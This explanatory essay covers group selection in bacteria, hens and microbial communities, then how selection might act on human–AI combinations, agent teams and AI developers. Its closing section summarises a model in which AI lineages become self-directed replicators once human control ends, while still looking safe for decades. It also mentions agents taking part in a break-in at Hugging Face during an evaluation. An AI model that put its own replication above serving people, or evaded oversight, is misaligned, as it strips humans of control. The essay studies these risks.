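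Mats now have offspring, even though the bacteria have no ability to reproduce as mats. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, and each new mat resembles its parent because it grew from one of the parent's cells. Selection can then favour cells that make long-lasting mats, even if those cells grow more slowly. Rainey argues that the mats could in time evolve their own way of reproducing and no longer need the reeds.

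### Ten generations of mats

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) replaced the reeds with glass vials in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* uses up the oxygen in still broth, which favours mutants that make a kind of glue and form a mat at the surface. Eventually, other mutants appear that live in the mat without making glue. When there are too many of these cheats, the mat collapses.

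In the experiment, the cheats served as the mat's offspring. One glue-making cell founded each mat. After six days the mat had to be intact and contain some cheats, and only the cheats went into a fresh vial. Within three days they had to produce glue-makers again, one of which founded the next mat. A line that failed at any stage went extinct.

Hammerschmidt and her colleagues first ran 120 lines without letting any line replace another, and all had died out by the sixth generation. They then divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line died, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it, which happened about five times per population in each generation. After ten generations all the populations had living lines, although the researchers occasionally had to restart one that had lost all eight.

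The evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors did, but their mats contained fewer cells. In the most successful line, a mutation had turned one of the genes that control the glue into a switch that cells could flip by gaining or losing a single DNA letter. The switch arose in one line and spread to all eight in its population.

A control experiment used the same number of lines and generations, but a glue-making cell founded both phases and the researchers discarded the cheats. These lines also left more offspring, but only because their individual cells had become better competitors. They did not get better at switching between the two types. Ten generations of groups therefore produced a trait that benefited the group but harmed its cells under only one of the two life cycles.

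The experiment also shows how different the two generation counts can be. Hammerschmidt and colleagues give the cells' generation time as an hour and the lines' as nine days, so there are about 216 cell generations for each mat generation. A million cell generations would include only about 4,600 mat generations.

They described the fitness of the lines as "decoupled" from that of the cells. Several of the same researchers discuss the limits of that metaphor in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022). One difficulty is that the fitness of the cells and the fitness of the lines are measured over different periods. A mat may have fewer cells than its rivals after six days, but those cells may still have more descendants after ten cycles if the rivals have died out by then.

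In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025), Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues put the most successful line through ten more generations, alongside a version with the switch disabled. Lines without the switch died often at first but improved quickly. In wide vials, where mats collapse more easily, they evolved a new switch based on a different gene. Lines that kept the switch in ordinary vials seldom died, and their fitness declined overall. Because so few lines died, better lines had few chances to replace others, so selection among lines was probably too weak to prevent the decline.

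*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a longer experiment in which four populations of eight lines had to switch repeatedly between making the glue and not making it. One population died out at the 48th switch. Two evolved mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the whole genome. The fourth lasted for 80 switches and evolved a repeated stretch of seven DNA letters that made just one gene about 10,000 times more likely to mutate. Lines with this repeat could turn the glue on and off reliably, and the share of lines that died at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

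The repeat took a long time to evolve. The gene had collected 24 mutations by the 41st switch, when the line that carried it began to take over. Later changes to the repeat evolved much faster. When Barnett and colleagues made lines switch every day in smaller cultures, ten rounds raised the average number of extra copies from one to eight. They call their set-up contrived and think that such strict selection among lines is probably limited in nature, although bacteria that must evade an immune system may experience it.

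### Hens and yellow wells

Breeders can also select groups directly. Hens that share a cage may injure or kill one another, so choosing the hens that lay best can mean choosing those that harm their cage-mates. The geneticist William Muir instead kept each family of hens in nine-bird cages and chose which whole families to breed by how their cages did. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. The same review describes experiments with flour beetles and a small plant in which selecting groups changed a trait that selecting individuals did not.

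Muir's experiment with hens showed that selection on groups can work within four generations. But the hens in a cage did not become a new kind of individual, because each hen could still breed without her cage-mates, and Muir, not the hens, maintained the groups. So selection on groups, though necessary for a major transition, is not sufficient.

Another of Rainey's examples more closely resembles the joining of unlike partners in the first complex cells. Experimenters started 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which look yellow together. Every two days, they discarded the 30 wells furthest from yellow and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the selected wells were still yellow. In a comparison where they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well.

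The two partners stayed together through the 35 rounds only because someone kept choosing yellow wells. Cells did not evolve to maintain the balance themselves during the experiment, but Rainey expects further selection to favour cells that do, and cites mathematical models in which this happens.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey thinks a similar arrangement could soon begin to join humans and AI. Suppose a law or custom gave every child an AI device loaded with what the parents' devices had learned. The devices could not reproduce, but their contents would pass down the family. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, selection would act on the combination. Rainey considers the first step easy because parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions.

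One objection is that a family could also hand down a hammer. Rainey accepts that hammer designs evolve too and can affect people's survival. But an AI system, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond, so people and AI systems could come to depend on each other much faster.

Rainey developed the idea in 2025 with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier. They imagine humans supplying reproduction and energy while AI manages information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They see early signs in AI's influence on who people date and which jobs they get, and in people's reliance on it to remember things and make decisions. These are signs of dependence, which a transition would probably involve, but people also depend on electricity without forming a new individual with it.

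In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey distinguishes three routes:

- **AI that lasts without reproducing.** Developers keep retraining and updating a system that many people use. It may influence which people have children, but no combination of human and AI reproduces, so this route alone does not lead to a transition. Rainey places today's large language models here.
- **AI that reproduces independently.** AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, then form partnerships with humans, much as two microbes did in the first complex cells.
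- **AI that people inherit.** Children receive AI systems derived from their parents', as in the 2023 proposal. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a transition that starts within a single lineage, since humans made the partner themselves.

If a line of language models is one long-lived system that its developer keeps updating, as Rainey describes it, then the releases from GPT-1 to GPT-6 are stages in that system's life rather than separate generations.

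On the inherited route, a human–AI combination could reproduce only as fast as humans do. Ten generations, which was enough for the bacterial mats to evolve their switch, would take about 250 years. So even if a law set up the arrangement next year, selection would need centuries to have much effect.

The AI half would also change too quickly to be inherited. OpenAI recently released a new version every 52 days on average, which would add up to about 175 versions in 25 years. A child's device would run the same current model as everyone else's, perhaps with some personal data from the parents. Rainey notes that humans and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got all their microbes from their mothers, but people get nearly all of their AI from outside the family. Unless a law also forbade updates, families would differ little in their AI, and most of the differences would not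 last until the next generation.

Other biologists doubt the idea more generally. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), including Szathmáry, call the field largely speculative in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, their introduction to the journal issue that contained Rainey's proposal. They ended the issue with Daniel McShea, who argues that humans have not become parts of a larger individual, are not doing so now and are unlikely to do so soon.

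Companies could avoid the problem of slow human generations. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, however, its owners could copy the system, hire new staff and produce an offspring company much like the first. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* also considers replicating organisations of humans and AI as a route to a transition. Fast-food chains already use manuals to copy much of a business. AI might let them copy more of it, and more exactly, but head office would still choose which branches to copy.

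### Teams of AI agents

Teams made up only of AI agents could have much shorter generations. A developer can start hundreds of agents within minutes and make exact copies of their instructions, shared memory and division of work. The technical obstacles to selecting whole teams are therefore small.

Large groups of agents already exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes equations and the roughly 1,200 in its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 of which took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. But a group can be large and coordinated without having descendants. For selection to act on groups, someone would have to copy a group's organisation into new groups, with some variation, and keep copying from the groups that did best.

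The best-documented cases of selection among AI systems involved many rounds of selection on individual members and none on teams. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected single coding agents over 80 rounds, and Hu and colleagues selected single models to merge. Engineers could easily run the same kind of search on whole teams, and some probably do something like it when they adjust how agents divide a job. Each round in which they kept, copied and varied a complete team would count as a group generation. Companies have little reason to publish records of these rounds, so the number of group generations is uncertain. The selection would still be breeding, since the engineers would decide which teams to copy.

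Selection of the kind Muir used on hens is easier to imagine. A developer could test several candidate models by running a team of copies of each, then keep the model whose team does best. Each team would be like a family of hens sharing a cage, selected for how the group performs. This could make a model more cooperative in very few rounds. But the next generation would inherit the model's parameters, not the team's organisation, and each copy could still work alone.

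According to *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups*, a study of quail, selection among groups works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, they rarely exchange members, and a failed group dies out completely. Teams of AI agents built from one model are easily related enough, because their members are identical copies. If every team uses the same model, though, the teams can differ only in their instructions, tools, memory and organisation. The other conditions are harder to meet. A developer can move a useful agent from one team to another in seconds, and shutting down a failed team does not remove its model from other teams.

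### A handful of developers

Selection could also act between developers, each with its own line of models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have three of the leading lines. Adding other developers of large models, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, might bring the total to about ten, depending on how close to the frontier a developer has to be to be included.

With so few competitors, luck matters a great deal. Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a variant which starts in one member of a population eventually takes over:

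chance of taking over ≈ (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

N is the size of the population and s is the variant's advantage per generation. The table compares a variant that has a 10 per cent advantage with one that has none.

| Competing lines | Chance with no advantage | Chance with a 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 18% |

In a population of a million, a variant with the advantage is about 180,000 times more likely to take over than one without it. Among ten lines, the advantage only doubles the chance, and among three it barely changes it. If one of three AI developers drove out the others, there would therefore be little reason to conclude that its models were better suited to survive.

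The formula overstates how much selection could have acted on AI lines, because it assumes that lines regularly die and that copies of other lines replace them. The GPT, Claude and Gemini lines have all continued since they began. Anthropic may be the closest example of an offspring developer, since its founders had worked at OpenAI, but they trained their own models instead of copying GPT's parameters. Rival developers also imitate each other's methods, so a good idea can spread without any line dying out. This makes the lines more alike and leaves fewer differences for selection to act on.

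Selection can act even when there are few lines. Hammerschmidt and colleagues ran 15 bacterial populations at once, and only one evolved the switch. Each population had only eight lines, but survivors filled about five vacancies in every generation. AI developers, by contrast, form a single population, and almost none of them drop out.

### Selection after human control ends

Lo and Zhao's coexistence paper estimates how long selection among AI lineages could take if humans stopped controlling it. In their model, a lineage is a set of many running copies that share inherited behaviour. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they assume lasts three months to a year.

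In each generation, every copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans or uses all of them to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Occasionally, with probability p, a shared failure hits all the copies. Humans then restore some of them, favouring those that have been helpful.

Helping humans is therefore a kind of insurance. In the simplest case, where humans restore only the aligned copies and AI systems can't restore themselves, a lineage whose copies are aligned a fraction f of the time has a long-run growth rate of:

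growth = p·ln(f) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − c·f) + a constant

The best value of f is p/c, up to a maximum of 1. If failures happen in 5 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, the most successful lineage is aligned half the time. It does best because it spreads its risk, like the birds that nest partly in the valley and partly on the hill.

Selection towards this value can be very slow, because lineages near it grow at almost the same rate. By the formula, a lineage that is aligned three quarters of the time falls behind the best one by about 0.5 per cent per generation. If the best lineage starts a tenth as common as the other, it takes at least 455 generations on average to catch up.

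An appendix to the paper simulates what happens when human control ends. The simulation starts with 101 types of lineage, ranging from never aligned to always aligned, and runs them through 40 generations in which humans penalise self-directed behaviour and reward helpfulness. The penalties and rewards then stop. Across the three cases, the median time for the average to come within 0.05 of the favoured value ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is about 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years.

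During the first human generation after control ended, the average lineage was still aligned at least 87 per cent of the time. In the long run, selection favoured lineages that were aligned only 48, 38 and 20 per cent of the time. The lowest rate is below the one third that the paper assumes humans need to survive. People living through the first few decades could easily conclude that the AI systems had stayed safe without supervision.

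Selection against aligned lineages is much faster when helping humans brings no advantage, as when humans restore all copies equally. If helping leaves a fully aligned lineage with 5 per cent fewer copies each generation than a self-directed one, its relative size would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value within 50 generations.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. No new types appear after the initial 101. Each lineage has so many copies that chance differences between them average out, and each copy acts independently. In the simulations, humans never change how they respond after control ends, and AI systems cannot restore themselves. Lo and Zhao say the model gives theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

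The model also leaves out learning and redesign. In their paper on the speed of adaptation, inherited learning cut the time from 145 generations to 22, so real AI systems might change much sooner than the simulated ones. But if only ten lineages existed instead of 101 types, the favoured mixture might not be among them. Lineages in the model also cannot merge into larger individuals, so even 2,200 generations of this selection would not be a major transition.
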